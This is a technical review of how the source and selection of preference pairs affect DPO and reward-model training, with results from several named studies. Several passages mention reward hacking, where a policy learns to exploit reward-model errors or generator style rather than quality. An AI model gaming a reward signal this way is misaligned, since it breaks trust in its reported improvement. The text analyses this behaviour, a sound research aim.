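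### Fixed pairs on the prompts of a judged pool

Curci and colleagues built their fixed pairs on the prompts of a judged dataset. They first trained six chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on pairs that preferred Qwen3-4B's responses over Qwen3-0.6B's. They then trained four of the six on four more model pairs, from the Qwen3, OLMo2 and Gemma2 families. They also trained OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the dataset was designed for, to check whether the prompts did not suit the other models.

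| Trained model | Average before DPO | Judged pool | Average of five fixed pairs | Nine-model pool without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 40.19 | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.42 | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 35.98 | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.93 | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | 38.75 | +4.80 | −0.14 | Not reported |

The first four rows show averages over seven benchmarks, and the last row shows an average over four. The judged pool did better in 25 of the 27 combinations of trained model and fixed pair. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which gained little from any of the data. For the four chat models in the table, more than half of the judged pool's advantage came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

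Curci and colleagues attribute the weak results to reward hacking. Their main evidence from training is that reward accuracy was about 27% higher for fixed pairs than for the judged pool, although the fixed pairs improved benchmark scores less. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher implicit reward than the rejected one.

Their argument assumes that the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses is the same in both kinds of data, but only the prompts were the same. The gap between a 32-billion-parameter model's answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's may be much clearer than the gap between two pooled answers. A judge's inconsistent choices are also harder to learn than a fixed rule. The higher reward accuracy shows that fixed pairs are easier to order, but not whether the policy orders them by style or by quality. Given the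 length and formatting differences in the same data, part of the explanation is probably that the policy learns to recognize which model wrote each response.

### More generators without a judge

If fixed pairs do poorly because the policy learns two generators' styles, adding generators should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues tested this with nine models, divided into high, middle and low tiers by benchmark score. For each prompt, they drew two models from different tiers and always chose the higher-tier model's response. This beat the average fixed pair for three of the four chat models. Across all four, the average gain was 0.42 points for fixed pairs, 1.01 for the nine-model pool and 2.54 for the judged pool.

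The nine-model pool does not remove the provenance shortcut. High-tier models always supplied the chosen response and low-tier models the rejected one, so only the three middle-tier models appeared on both sides. A learner that recognised all nine models could still predict every label. If the policies did rely on the shortcut less, this may be because using it required learning nine styles instead of two.

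The nine-model pool's improvement over fixed pairs also came entirely from IFEval. Without it, the average gain was 0.08 points for the pool and 0.24 for the fixed pairs. IFEval was one of the three benchmarks used to form the tiers, and the generators' own scores on it ranged from 16% to 77%. The pool may therefore have improved instruction-following because its chosen and rejected responses differed so much in that skill, not because it had more generators.

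A smaller pool provides a cleaner test of diversity because it reuses seven of the eight models from the fixed pairs. Three large models supplied the chosen responses, and four smaller ones supplied the rejected responses. The average gain was 0.65 points, compared with 0.42 for the fixed pairs. That difference is too small to be convincing, because a single programming problem in one of the benchmarks can change a model's average by 0.09 points.

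Most of the gap to the judged pool remains after adding generators, but the judge may not account for all of what remains, because the judged pool also contains different responses. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel existing responses, they found no overall gain, although that dataset had only two generators. A judge may help more in a varied pool, where it is harder to predict the better response from which models wrote the pair. Having a judge relabel the nine-model pairs would measure its contribution directly.

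### Why the two studies disagree

The closest comparison uses two OLMo2 models that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. On the four benchmarks common to both tests, judged data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by an average of 7.0 points and the 1-billion-parameter model's by 4.8. Fixed pairs raised the larger model's average by 6.1 points and lowered the smaller one's by 0.1. Benchmark versions and scoring may differ slightly between the tests, but not enough to explain this contrast.

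| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained in the main comparisons | Tülu-3-8B-SFT and OLMo-2-7B-SFT | Six chat models of 1.5B to 8B, and OLMo2-1B-SFT |
| Fixed pairs | Neighbouring sizes of Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.2 | Qwen3, OLMo2 and Gemma2, with the chosen model 3 to 53 times larger |
| Prompts | From the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 preference data | From the OLMo2-1B preference data |
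| Sampling | Most likely token each time, at least for the Llama pairs | Temperature of 0.2 |
| Responses cut off at the length limit | Apparently kept | Discarded |
| Training | One pass over at least 100,000 pairs, 32 at a time | 1,000 steps of 128 pairs |

Sampling temperature is an unlikely cause, because always taking the most likely token (a temperature of zero) should make a generator's habits even more consistent than a temperature of 0.2 does. The prompts are also an unlikely cause, because the two OLMo2 models used preference data from the same project, and the judged responses to those prompts worked well in both cases.

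The choice of generators may matter more. In Geng and colleagues' data, the rejected responses were longer on average, possibly because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Rejecting such text could teach the policy something useful. In Curci and colleagues' Qwen3 and Gemma2 pairs, the chosen response was usually longer, so the policy could learn to prefer length instead. But their OLMo2 pairs also gave weak results, even though the chosen and rejected responses barely differed in length.

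Some rejected responses may also have been too good for OLMo2-1B-SFT. It scored 52% on GSM8K, but in three of the five pairs, the model that generated the rejected responses scored at least 67%. Training on those three pairs lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's average, while the two pairs with Qwen3-0.6B raised it slightly. This resembles the harm that Geng and colleagues saw when both generators were far stronger than the trained model. The pattern does not extend to the chat models, for which OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B was always one of the two best pairs.

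Training settings are another possible explanation. Curci and colleagues found that higher learning rates badly damaged models trained on fixed pairs, so they searched among lower ones. Geng and colleagues used the same learning rate but trained for at least three times as many steps. Training at a very low rate for only 1,000 steps may have left some models almost unchanged, which would fit average gains so close to zero. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) shows that such settings can determine whether training reduces accuracy. The developers' model, which activates only some of its parts for each token, lost accuracy when trained on the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs. An ordinary model did not, and the loss disappeared once the developers turned off the mechanisms that spread work across those parts.

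No experiment has yet separated the effect of the generators from the effects of the trained model and the settings. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the Qwen2.5-3B and 1.5B pairs would show whether the generators caused the difference.

### Two generators, many generators and one

Curci and colleagues tested no same-model pairs, and all their datasets used at least two generators. Their finding that nine generators can be better than two therefore does not show how a single generator would have performed. The finding does not contradict the safety experiments of Wang and colleagues, in which same-model pairs did better than a pool. In the comparison both studies made, fixed-role pairs gave worse results than judged pools.

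Using either one generator or many can improve on a fixed pair, because both weaken the link between generator and label. But a strong link does not always prevent learning, as the results with Tülu-3-8B-SFT show.

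## On-policy against off-policy pairs

The same-model pairs in Wang and colleagues' safety experiment were also on-policy, so their advantage could come from either property. Separating the two effects requires pairs in which both responses come from one model other than the one being trained. Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B on such pairs from aya-3B and compared the result with training on EuroLLM-9B's own responses.

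### Pairs written by another model

The prompts were 20,000 instructions from Olmo 3's training data, in English and in machine translations into six other European languages. One reward model selected all the pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained on one language at a time and on all seven together, then tested each language separately, which gives 14 settings. They used 32 datasets from EuroEval, a collection covering reading comprehension, knowledge, commonsense reasoning, grammar and word meaning. The baseline was EuroLLM-9B before this training.

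| | Pairs from EuroLLM-9B itself | Pairs from aya-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that improved, out of 14 | 10 | 7 or 8, depending on rounding |
| Largest gain in any setting | 3.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Average change over the 14 settings | +0.55 | +0.14 |
| Average change on 6 tests of answering questions about a passage | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Average change on the other 26 tests | +0.3 | +0.4 |

EuroLLM-9B's own responses did better overall, but their advantage in the averages comes entirely from the six passage tests. These tests score how much the model's answer overlaps with a reference answer, so part of the gain may come from more exact wording. On the other 26 tests, almost all of the average gain from aya-3B's pairs comes from one Danish test of word meaning, where the score rose by 11 points. EuroLLM-9B's own responses still did better in 33 of the 52 comparisons on these 26 tests.

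Zhang and colleagues conclude that whether data is on-policy matters more than its quality. They say the effect appears whichever model supplies the off-policy responses, but they report results only for EuroLLM-9B trained on responses from aya-3B. The reward model gave aya-3B's responses lower scores on average, and their lower sampling temperature probably made them more alike. The comparison therefore changed response quality as well as the generator, though it kept the same selector.

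aya-3B's own results also suggest that its pairs were a weak source of training for these tests. For aya-3B the pairs were on-policy, yet its average gain on EuroEval was only 0.06 points. The training did change its open-ended answers. One judge model preferred the tuned aya-3B to the original in all seven languages, with win rates from 55.5% to 66.3%, while a second judge favoured the original in two of them. Zhang and colleagues report no such test for the EuroLLM-9B trained on aya-3B's pairs, so the size of the on-policy benefit in open-ended writing remains unknown.

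The difference between the two sources was much larger with imitation. Training EuroLLM-9B to copy aya-3B's highest-scoring responses lowered its scores by an average of 5.7 points, compared with 0.4 when it copied its own. DPO on aya-3B's pairs did not cause such a drop. This may be partly because DPO used a learning rate 40 times lower, but DPO also learns from the difference between two responses, and aya-3B's usual way of writing appears in both.

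### What cancels when one model writes both responses

A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, makes this argument more exact. Let $\pi_c(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a response appears as the chosen one for a prompt, and $\pi_r(y\mid x)$ the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the two responses in a pair are independent, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

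$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The exponent magnifies small differences. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that is chosen twice as often as it is rejected has its probability multiplied by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before rescaling.

When model A writes every chosen response and model B every rejected one, the ratio is A's probability of writing the text divided by B's. It therefore reflects every difference between the two models' writing, including differences unrelated to quality.

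Now suppose that one generator writes both. The chosen response is the better of two samples, and the rejected response is the worse of two other samples, which keeps them independent. Let $g(y\mid x)$ be the generator's probability of writing a response, and $q$ the share of its responses that the selector ranks below that one. Then

$$\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}=\frac{2\,g(y\mid x)\,q}{2\,g(y\mid x)\,(1-q)}=\frac{q}{1-q}$$

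The generator's probability of producing a response cancels out of the ratio. A response that beats 90% of the others has a ratio of 9, and one that beats 10% has a ratio of one ninth, regardless of how likely the generator is to produce either. The selector's preferences still affect the ratio because they determine $q$.

This cancellation needs only a shared generator, so it works equally well for on-policy and off-policy pairs. On-policy sampling matters for the other factor in the formula, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The trained model mostly writes text that was already likely under the reference model, and on-policy pairs train it to rank that text. When EuroLLM-9B is trained on aya-3B's pairs, it has to apply what it learned from aya-3B's text to its own. How well this works depends on generalisation, which the formula does not describe.

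### Two rounds of training in four orders

By 2024 the evidence seemed to favour on-policy data in general. Fahim Tajwar and colleagues argued that year that preference training should use on-policy responses even when they are not especially good. The Tülu 3 team found that adding the trained model's own responses to a pool from other models improved average results. But this put some on-policy text into mixed-generator pairs, so it provides little evidence about same-model pairs.

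Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that whether on-policy data is best depends on the model. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using either off-policy or on-policy data in each round, and tested all four combinations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training, while Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-2 had only been trained to imitate example conversations.

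The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback's pool, and each on-policy pair was two samples from the current model. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds, and both used the same prompts, so neither the labeller nor the prompts can explain the differences. However, the comparison changes both factors in the two-by-two table at once, from mixed-generator and off-policy to same-model and on-policy. The scores are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4's answers on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0.

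| Training data | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Pool | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own responses | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Pool, then pool | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Pool, then own responses | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own responses, then pool | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own responses twice | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from the pool in the first round, and its own responses were again better in the second. For Zephyr, the order mattered a great deal. It gained less than half as much from its own responses as from the pool in the first round, but after a round on the pool, its own responses raised its win rate by 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on the pool. Phi-2 did slightly better with the pool from every starting point, but all its results lie between 4.2% and 6.4%, and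 sampling error could explain most of that range.

In a further experiment on Zephyr, Sun and colleagues tested the remaining combination by having Llama-3 write both responses to each prompt, again with PairRM as the selector.

| Pairs used to train Zephyr | Type of pair | First round, from 8.1% | Second round, after the pool, from 20.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's pool | Mixed-generator, off-policy | 20.8% | 23.8% |
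| Llama-3 on both sides | Same-model, off-policy | 13.5% | 29.3% |
| Zephyr on both sides | Same-model, on-policy | 13.7% | 33.3% |

In the first round, same-model pairs from Zephyr and from Llama-3 performed equally well, but pooled pairs beat both by about 7 points.

In the second round, replacing the pool with Llama-3's pairs added 5.5 points, and replacing Llama-3's responses with Zephyr's own added another 4.0. The first change introduced both a single generator and better text. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama-3 response to the pool's chosen response 59% of the time, after correction for length. The 4.0-point gain is closer to a pure on-policy effect, because both sets are same-model pairs with two samples per prompt and the same selector. Zephyr's responses were probably no better than Llama-3's, so quality is unlikely to explain the gain. The evidence is still thin, because the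 gain disappears without the correction for length, with win rates of 36.9% for Zephyr's own responses and 37.0% for Llama-3's.

### The two-stage account

Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing preference training into two stages, which they call preference injection and preference fine-tuning. In the injection stage, a model has learned little about what the selector rewards and rarely produces good responses, so it learns most from diverse pairs. In the fine-tuning stage, it writes reasonably good responses and gains most from high-quality ones. In their account, Llama-3 was in the fine-tuning stage throughout, Zephyr reached it after a round of training on the pool, and Phi-2 never reached it.

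To decide which stage a model is in, they compare its own responses with those in the pool. For each prompt, they take two responses from each source and have the selector judge all four match-ups between the sources. If the model's own responses win more match-ups than the pool's across all prompts, the model is in the later stage and should train on its own responses. Otherwise, it should train on the pool. The check used 2,000 prompts and took about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training.

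The justification starts from an ideal model whose probabilities rank any two responses as the selector would. To judge whether the current model or the pool is closer to this ideal, Sun and colleagues count how often each source's probabilities rank a pair of responses as the selector does. They assume that each source always assigns higher probability to its own response than to the other's. The current model's ranking then matches the selector's exactly when the selector prefers the current model's response, so the count reduces to a win rate.

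The rule was correct for eight of the nine starting points in the main experiment. Llama-3's responses won between 62% and 69% of the match-ups, and Phi-2's won between 23% and 25%. Zephyr's won 40% at the start and 66% after a round on the pool. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own responses, when it won 58% of the match-ups but gained 8.5 points from the pool and only 5.5 from its own responses. Sun and colleagues explain this by a separate quality comparison, which put Zephyr's responses slightly below the pool's, at 46%. The rule also favored the pool for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B from every starting point, and the pool gave the better result each time.

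This is a useful practical test, but it measures relative quality and does not detect a stage of learning. Quality alone cannot explain Zephyr's first round either, because Llama-3's responses were better than the pool's but improved Zephyr less. Sun and colleagues attribute the pool's success to diversity, which they measure as the difference between a model's log-probabilities for the two responses in a pair. Mixing generators increases that difference, so the measure does not separate diversity from the number of generators.

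The quality gap within each pair is another possible explanation, since it is probably wider in the pool than between two random samples from one model. Zephyr's answers were also short at first, averaging 824 characters, and gave PairRM few long ones to choose from. After one round, its answers averaged 1,903 characters when it trained on the pool and 1,278 when it trained on its own responses. Repeating the first round with the best and worst of 64 Zephyr samples would show whether a wider gap between its own responses could match the effect of the pool.

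### The quality of the chosen response

Pan and colleagues tested quality more directly by varying it deliberately while keeping the selector the same. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on off-policy pairs built from responses pooled from several existing sources. A reward model had sorted the responses to each prompt into five tiers.

On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was always the worst one, raising the chosen response from the second-lowest tier to the highest increased the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% regardless of the rejected response's tier.

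Improving the chosen response in a pair usually also widens the reward gap between it and the rejected response, so Pan and colleagues varied the two separately. With the gap held at about 3.5 points, improving the chosen responses raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. Narrowing the gap from 3.5 to 1.9 points while keeping the chosen responses fixed lowered the win rate only from 33.0% to 31.6%. The better and worse chosen responses probably also differ in which models wrote them, which could account for some of the gain from improving them.

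The formula above suggests that the quality of chosen responses matters, but it does not limit the policy to that quality. If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the best policy writes exactly like the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that a model is unlikely to become much better than its chosen responses. At the usual values of $\beta$, the exponent moves the policy past the chosen responses, further in whatever direction separates them from the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues saw this when training on chosen responses with one more heading than the rejected ones led to dozens of headings per answer.

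Pan and colleagues then mixed on-policy responses into the data. Only the rejected responses came from the model being trained, so these additions belong in the mixed-generator, partly on-policy cell.

| Average reward of chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.93 | None | 34.5% | 80.8% | 58.6% |
| −0.93 | 10% | 39.4% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
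| −0.93 | 20% | 39.2% | 81.9% | 56.4% |
| −4.18 | None | 25.8% | 79.3% | 56.1% |
| −4.18 | 10% | 27.7% | 80.0% | 56.2% |
| −4.18 | 20% | 27.4% | 79.6% | 56.2% |

Making 10% of the data on-policy added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval when the chosen responses were good, but only 1.9 when they were poor. Doubling the share to 20% added nothing more. Pan and colleagues stopped there because earlier researchers, including the Tülu 3 team, had warned that too much on-policy data can make training unstable. Llama-3's results in the two-round study show that training entirely on a model's own responses can work well, at least when the model generates both the chosen and rejected responses.

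The gain is also notable because the chosen response in these added pairs always comes from another source, as it did in the pairs that produced Wang and colleagues' least safe models. Here, however, such pairs were a small part of the data, a reward model had ranked the chosen responses highly, and the tests measured general ability instead of safety.

### When only the rejected response is on-policy

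Pan and colleagues also analyse the case where the chosen responses stay fixed while the current policy generates new rejected ones throughout training. They prove that, for small $\beta$, DPO is then nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The argument starts from the DPO gradient, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. A small $\beta$ keeps the margins small, so every pair gets a weight of about one half. Lowering the log-probabilities of random samples from the policy has no effect on average, because the probabilities must sum to one and the individual changes cancel. The only remaining effect is to raise the log-probability of the chosen responses, as imitation does.

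In their experiment, the two methods gave similar results. On UltraFeedback prompts, the AlpacaEval win rate was 37.6% with new rejected responses and 35.8% with imitation. The GSM8K scores were 79.7% and 79.5%. On a second set of prompts, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%.

This result applies only to random rejected samples drawn from the current policy as it trains. In the mixing experiment, the rejected responses were generated beforehand and selected by quality, so their effects need not cancel. The result also does not apply when the policy writes both responses, because selection then makes the chosen and rejected responses different, and that difference is the entire training signal.

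### Choosing among one model's samples

The signal in same-model pairs comes from selection, so it matters which samples are paired. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, the best pairs used a rejected response that scored about two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the lowest-scoring response.

This rule makes a difference only with many samples. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 16 samples is on average about 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, so the sample nearest to two standard deviations below is usually the lowest one. The lowest of 64 is about 2.3 below and the lowest of 200 about 2.7 below, so the rule can pick a less extreme sample. Zhang and colleagues drew 64 samples because *Finding the Sweet Spot* had found that results level off beyond about 60.

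In one of their examples, EuroLLM-9B's highest-scoring response to a question about a drain plug was coherent and relevant, while the response scoring two standard deviations below the mean invented a connection with self-driving vehicles. For a harmful request, all the sampled responses were refusals, and the highest-scoring one also suggested ethical alternatives. A pair of these refusals can improve how the model refuses but contains no example of harmful compliance to reject.

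The choice of rejected response seems to matter more when both responses come from one model than it does in Pan and colleagues' pools. *Finding the Sweet Spot* reports much worse results when the rejected response came from the upper part of the distribution. Two good samples from one model probably differ very little, while responses from the top two tiers of a pool can still differ clearly. Pan and colleagues also expect DPO to fail when the chosen and rejected distributions are nearly the same. Once the two responses differ enough, making the rejected one worse may add little. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best sample with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

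A wide difference in score helps only if the score measures something useful. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses per prompt from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images, and trained it on pairs of its own responses. Both datasets they compared were therefore same-model and on-policy, and differed only in selection method.

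One method filtered responses by outcome, a coarse signal such as whether the final answer was correct. Training on its pairs lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 81.1% to 75.8%. The other method scored responses against a checklist written for each question, with points for essential facts and intermediate steps, and training on its pairs raised the average to 82.7%. The 6.9-point difference between the methods is larger than any on-policy effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, although the models and tasks are not comparable.

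Yu and colleagues also varied the gap in checklist score between the chosen and rejected responses. On a separate in-house benchmark, the pairs with the widest gaps gave an average of 61.0%, random pairs 60.8%, and pairs with the narrowest permitted gaps 60.0%. Their rules also required the chosen response to meet nearly all the essential criteria and the rejected one to fall clearly short on them. Dropping both requirements lowered the average to 58.4%. A clear difference on the essential criteria therefore seems to matter more than the widest gap in score.

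On-policy pairs also become outdated as the policy changes, but sampling new ones throughout training does not always help. Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B either on pairs collected once or on pairs that it generated continuously. The fixed pairs raised its average score on Danish tests by about 0.6 points, while the continuous version stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy in the continuous version learned to exploit the reward model's errors. That version also had only 16 samples per prompt instead of 64, so its pairs may have been worse.

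## Separately trained reward models and the tests used on them

Most experiments on the source of preference pairs train policies with DPO. A separate reward model only scores responses, which come from a policy that keeps changing during reinforcement learning. Researchers usually test it by its accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a correct answer. By that rule, a reward model that scored responses only by which model wrote them would tie on every same-model pair and be 50% accurate on those pairs, however well it did on mixed-model ones.

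### One reward model, five mixtures of pairs

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, come closest to comparing the two kinds of pair directly. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to follow instructions, and used it both as the policy and as the starting point for five reward models. They trained all five on UltraFeedback prompts, taking the response pairs for some prompts from UltraFeedback's pool of models and sampling both responses from the Pythia policy for the rest. A single separate reward model, ArmoRM, labelled every pair and supplied the correct answers in the tests.

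| Prompts with the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| None | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

Training the reward model only on the policy's own pairs, instead of pooled pairs, raised its accuracy on the policy's test pairs by 7.3 points and lowered it on UltraFeedback's by 13.2. When pooled pairs were kept for a quarter of the prompts, accuracy on UltraFeedback's pairs was 10.2 points higher than with full replacement, and accuracy on the policy's pairs was only 0.4 points lower.

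In theory, pairs from one model contain no information about how different models' typical answers compare, and a modest number of pooled pairs may be enough to supply it. A simpler explanation is that a reward model does better on text that resembles its training data. UltraFeedback's responses probably read quite unlike Pythia's, so training on even a few of them would help.

The policy's own pairs were both same-model and on-policy, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

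### How far apart the scores are

Razin and colleagues then trained the Pythia policy against each reward model. They argue that accuracy is a poor guide to how well this works, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning compares responses from the current policy, and if they all score nearly the same, the policy has little to learn from. The last column of the table measures this spread. For two random responses $y$ and $y'$ from the policy,

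$$\text{Var}\,[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Reward variance is therefore half the average squared margin on same-model, on-policy pairs before any selection. Training on such pairs teaches a reward model to separate these responses, and doubled the variance in the experiment.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$. Halving the variance raises this minimum by 26%. The result holds for any reward model, including a perfectly accurate one. To show this, they compressed ArmoRM's scores to a variance of 0.111 without changing their order. The policy trained on these scores improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models.

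Across the five reward models and this artificial sixth, variance correlated at 0.83 with the policy's true improvement after one pass over the prompts. Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs correlated at −0.51, though part of that is due to the artificial model's design. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, at 0.94. Razin and colleagues also report that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own responses worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

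A reward model with a provenance shortcut, scoring responses only by which model generated them, would give all of one policy's responses the same score, so its variance would be zero. The pool-trained reward model has the lowest variance of the five, but a low value is not evidence of a shortcut, because ArmoRM itself has a variance of only 0.256 on the same scale.

### Best and worst samples from one policy

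Training a reward model on the policy's own responses was already an established idea. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) first trains a base preference model on human-labelled pairs. It then samples 64 responses per prompt from the policy, uses the base model to pick the best and the worst in a tournament, and trains a new reward model on an equal mixture of human-labelled pairs and these new pairs.

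Their tests on Reddit summaries included two other ways of choosing pairs from the same policy. The first column of results shows accuracy on held-out human labels. For the second column, each reward model scored 64 responses, and a separate preference model compared the highest-scoring one with an ordinary response from the policy.

| Training data | Accuracy on human-labelled pairs | Win rate of the response it picks |
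|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus two random samples per prompt | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus the best sample over a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus the best sample over the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

All the added pairs were same-model and on-policy, but those made from two random samples per prompt brought no benefit. Pace and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels, because the base model has to judge many pairs whose responses are nearly equal in quality. Pairing the best and worst samples makes the judgments easier.

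The method has a guarantee. Suppose that each prompt has some pair of responses on which people would all agree, and that the base model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer one response to another is never off by more than $\epsilon$. Then, as the number of samples grows, the true preference probability for the selected pair is at least $1-2\epsilon$. The factor of 2 arises because the base model may overestimate this probability by $\epsilon$ for the selected pair and underestimate it by $\epsilon$ for the pair with the clearest true preference. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the label is right at least 80% of the time.

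Correct labels do not rule out a stylistic cue, because choosing the extremes also magnifies any bias in the base model.

The new best-and-worst pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points, while doubling the human pairs usually adds about 1 point. Pace and colleagues suggest that this is because the policy had not necessarily written the responses in the human data. The policy assigned probabilities orders of magnitude higher to the new responses than to the human-labelled ones. But GPT-4 agreed with the new labels more often than with even the most confident human labels, so the two sources also differ in label quality.

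Another test, which kept the generator fixed and varied only how typical the responses were, also found that training on the policy's usual output helped most with judging that output. Dropping the new pairs whose responses the policy was least likely to write made the reward model better at picking from 64 responses, but it improved accuracy on the human pairs less than filtering by label confidence did.

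The same construction soon became common for training policies directly. SimPO, for example, pairs the best and worst samples in this way.

### Retraining on reweighted pairs

Ackermann and colleagues reweight old preference pairs to favour those that the current policy is likely to write. They tested this method on Reddit summaries and short chatbot answers, using pairs in which the initial policy had written both responses. A strong public reward model provided both the labels and the final evaluation in place of people.

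Training ran in three stages of 100,000 samples. Between stages, the reward model was retrained on the same pairs with new weights. The reference point of the Kullback-Leibler penalty was also moved from the initial policy to the latest one, since the retrained reward model should be accurate near that policy. The win rates below are against each dataset's reference response.

| Trained model and task | Standard reinforcement learning | With reweighted retraining |
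|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia-1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method helped in all six settings, but the reweighting accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate run with Pythia-1B, standard training reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from moving the reference point. The remaining 4 points are not far above the 2 to 3 points of variation between runs for this model.

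The power to which Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights also seems to matter little. If a pair has become $10^{40}$ times as likely under the current policy, its weight is about 1.1 with a power of 0.001 and about 16 with a power of 0.03. But four settings in this range gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no consistent trend, compared with 64.4% for standard training.

They also compared their method with one that samples fresh pairs from the current policy and labels them automatically. The sampling method did worse than standard training in three of the four settings where they tried it, even though its pairs were same-model and on-policy, like the random pairs in *West-of-N*.

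### When the reward model and the policy have different origins

Malik and colleagues found another kind of mismatch when they used reward models from their benchmark, RewardBench 2, in reinforcement learning. The benchmark contains 1,865 prompts, most with one correct and three incorrect responses. The team trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and averaged the results over nine tasks. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO.

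The reward models in the table below all trained for one pass at the same learning rate. The Tülu and Skywork datasets are public collections of preference pairs. In the best-of-16 test, each reward model picked one of 16 responses by Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on a different set of tasks. Cells with two values show results from two runs.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
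|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Tülu | 60.0, 59.1 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9, 71.9 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |

The reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest benchmark scores, but the policies trained with them performed worst. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They call such a reward model "on-policy", referring to its base model rather than the preference pairs it was trained on.

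In the rows with only Tülu data, both kinds of reward model were trained on the same pairs, but the policy still scored 3 to 4 points lower with the Llama-based one. The difference therefore cannot come from which models generated the pairs.

In the Skywork row, leaving out the Tülu data lowered the policy's score by 1 to 2 points. Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to training prompts that no longer matched those used in PPO. But the Tülu data also contain responses from Tülu-3-8B-SFT itself, so the loss of on-policy text may also have contributed.

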